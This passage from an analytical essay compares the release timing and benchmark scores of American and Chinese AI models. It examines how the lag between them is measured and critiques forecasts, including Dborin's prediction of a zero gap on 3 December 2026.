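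The date used for Mythos Preview hardly changes the lag, because American models had already passed Kimi K2.6's score in November 2025. They passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February would lengthen Kimi K3's lag by nine days, but that compares Mythos Preview's internal date with Kimi K3's public one.

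A consistent count would use internal dates for both groups:

lag from internal use = lag from release + (leader's holding time − trailing developer's holding time)

The holding time is how long a developer uses a model before releasing it. If both sides hold their models for six weeks, the lag stays the same.

Whether to count Mythos Preview will matter more once a Chinese model comes close to it. Suppose a Chinese model scores just below Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI score of 160 and came out on 9 June. If only generally available models count, the Chinese model's lag is measured from that day. If Mythos Preview counts too, the lag is 63 days longer when measured from its announcement and 105 days longer when measured from the start of its internal use.

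scaling01 argues that comparisons of released models understate the American lead. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July because the law on releasing models with dangerous capabilities was uncertain, and more thorough safety testing might add another month to their holding times.

scaling01 went further and wrote that nobody would have talked of catching up if Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already been out. Both came out in early September. Seven weeks later, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, so the talk of catching up outlived the releases. Version 5.0 of the index reversed that order within days and put GPT-6 Astra 11 points ahead.

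Chinese developers also have unreleased models. Moonshot must have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for some time before 23 October, though it's unclear how long. Raschka's caveat that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models applies to both countries. EconoTimes mentions a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers, with conditions for publishing their weights. If it is genuine, it suggests that DeepSeek may sometimes withhold the weights of its strongest models.

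However, a late release doesn't always mean that the developer held back a finished model. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In that case, the better model may not exist yet, and the longer lag is real.

American developers probably hold models longer before release at the moment, but without internal dates from Chinese developers nobody can say by how much. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Buyers can only use what is on sale, and people defending networks against attackers who download a model need the date its weights were released. Internal use matters more to someone comparing national power, because a company can use a model for its own research long before selling it.

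### When Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level

A forward-looking lag avoids some of these difficulties because it starts from one model. In July, scaling01 extended the ECI trends of the Chinese frontier and of two Chinese developers until they reached 161, and measured the lags from 7 April.

| Trend | Date it reaches 161 | Forward-looking lag | 90% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
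| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

The central estimates can't all be right, because the Chinese frontier is the best score of any Chinese model and so must reach 161 no later than Moonshot does. They conflict because scaling01 fitted a separate line to each set of models, and the line for China rises more slowly than those for the two fast-improving developers. If the Moonshot trend is right, 8.6 months is the upper limit for China as a whole.

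No Chinese model had reached an ECI score of 161 by 1 September, when Kimi K3 led them with 157.33. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached it since, but an ECI score would be needed to confirm that. It scores higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores 74.7 on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench in Moonshot's own results, republished by IT之家. CAISI had measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, possibly under different conditions.

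If Kimi K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview, China caught up in 199 days, or six and a half months, measured from one announcement to the other. The match would have come sooner than any of the central estimates and two weeks before the start of Moonshot's interval. But the evidence for a match comes from kinds of tests on which Kimi models do well. Kimi K3 trailed by more months on the ECI than on the Intelligence Index, and its successor could too.

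### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In *Prediction* (2026), Jamie Dborin, founder of the company Doubleword, made the forecast of a zero gap from a chart that was circulating on Twitter. The backward-looking lag between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to the lags reaches zero around 3 December 2026.

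Dborin checked the date by repeating the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The average lag across them was just under five months and barely changed over the whole period. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks the lag had grown moderately. The trend in the headline index therefore seems to be due in large part to coding, and Dborin concluded that the gap might even be growing.

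The gap had not closed by 3 December. On the Progress Index that day, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a lag that Raschka calculated as 93 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, and Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. That 18-point gap depends on running Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives it 62 points at the next setting down, level with its closest rivals. The gap is then 15 points. On 4 December EconoTimes still put the gap at 11 to 12 points, which was its size in late October, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

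Dborin's line came from an older version of the Intelligence Index, so these standings are not quite a fair test. Version 4.3 was closer to the version used in the forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. No closed model had more than 53 points on 7 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 58 on 22 September, so closed models first reached 55 between those dates, assuming small revisions to the index didn't change these scores. In that case, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 to 46 days behind when Moonshot announced it, and would have been 72 to 87 days behind on 3 December. Even at its lowest, the lag on this index was above zero, though it had shrunk a good deal since June, when GLM-5.2 came out 3.4 months behind.

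#### Why a straight line through lags misleads

A straight line through lags involves a strong assumption about both groups. Suppose the closed frontier gains a points a year and the open-weight frontier gains b points a year, both at a constant pace. The lag then changes steadily:

change in lag per month = 1 − b / a (in months)

The largest lag that yaroslavvb found was 9.8 months, in December 2024. For the lag to reach zero in two years, it has to shrink by about 0.4 months every month, so open-weight models must improve about 40 percent faster than closed ones throughout. That is possible for a while because, as scaling01 points out, catching up is easier than developing new capabilities when the leaders have already shown which direction works. Distillation may help too. These advantages shrink as the trailing group catches up, so the past pace gives little reason to expect the lag to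 keep falling to zero.

The data also contain less information than a chart with a point for every month or day suggests. In the 148 days from January to May 2026, the lag dropped suddenly only twice, when Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 were released. On every other day it grew by one day, regardless of any unreleased work in the labs. A line fitted to such a series depends heavily on where the series starts, and this one starts near a peak.

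Raschka's figures for lag at release, which use the Progress Index for all dates, show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days that November.

A forecast made from an index also depends on the tests staying the same. When version 5.0 of the index replaced version 4.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot's own figures show one reason. On the full Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi scored 51 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60. On the refined set of questions that replaced it in the index, they scored 39 and 61.

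#### Trends that cross and trends that don't

scaling01 fitted trends to the scores of each group instead of to the lags between them. On the ECI, the American and Chinese trends never cross. OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, so by the formula above Moonshot's lag behind OpenAI would grow by almost half a month a year. Anthropic gains 18.1 points a year even without Mythos Preview. "Never" is a strong word for slopes this close, however. Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year, faster than OpenAI, and would overtake it eventually if both trends held.

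On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's curves do cross, with Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, a year after Dborin's date, and Moonshot passing Anthropic in February 2027. Both methods predict a crossing on this index, so whether the gap closes depends more on the index than on the method, which mostly affects when it closes. None of scaling01's dates has arrived yet.

Other forecasts suggest that the lag will grow. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to increase from 3–6 months to as much as nine months, because the United States has restricted the rental of advanced chips in Asia and American developers have made their models harder to copy. The article doesn't show how it arrives at nine months. On the Progress Index, the open-weight lag will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 unless an open-weight model has scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 by then. EconoTimes reports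 that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not come out until 2027.
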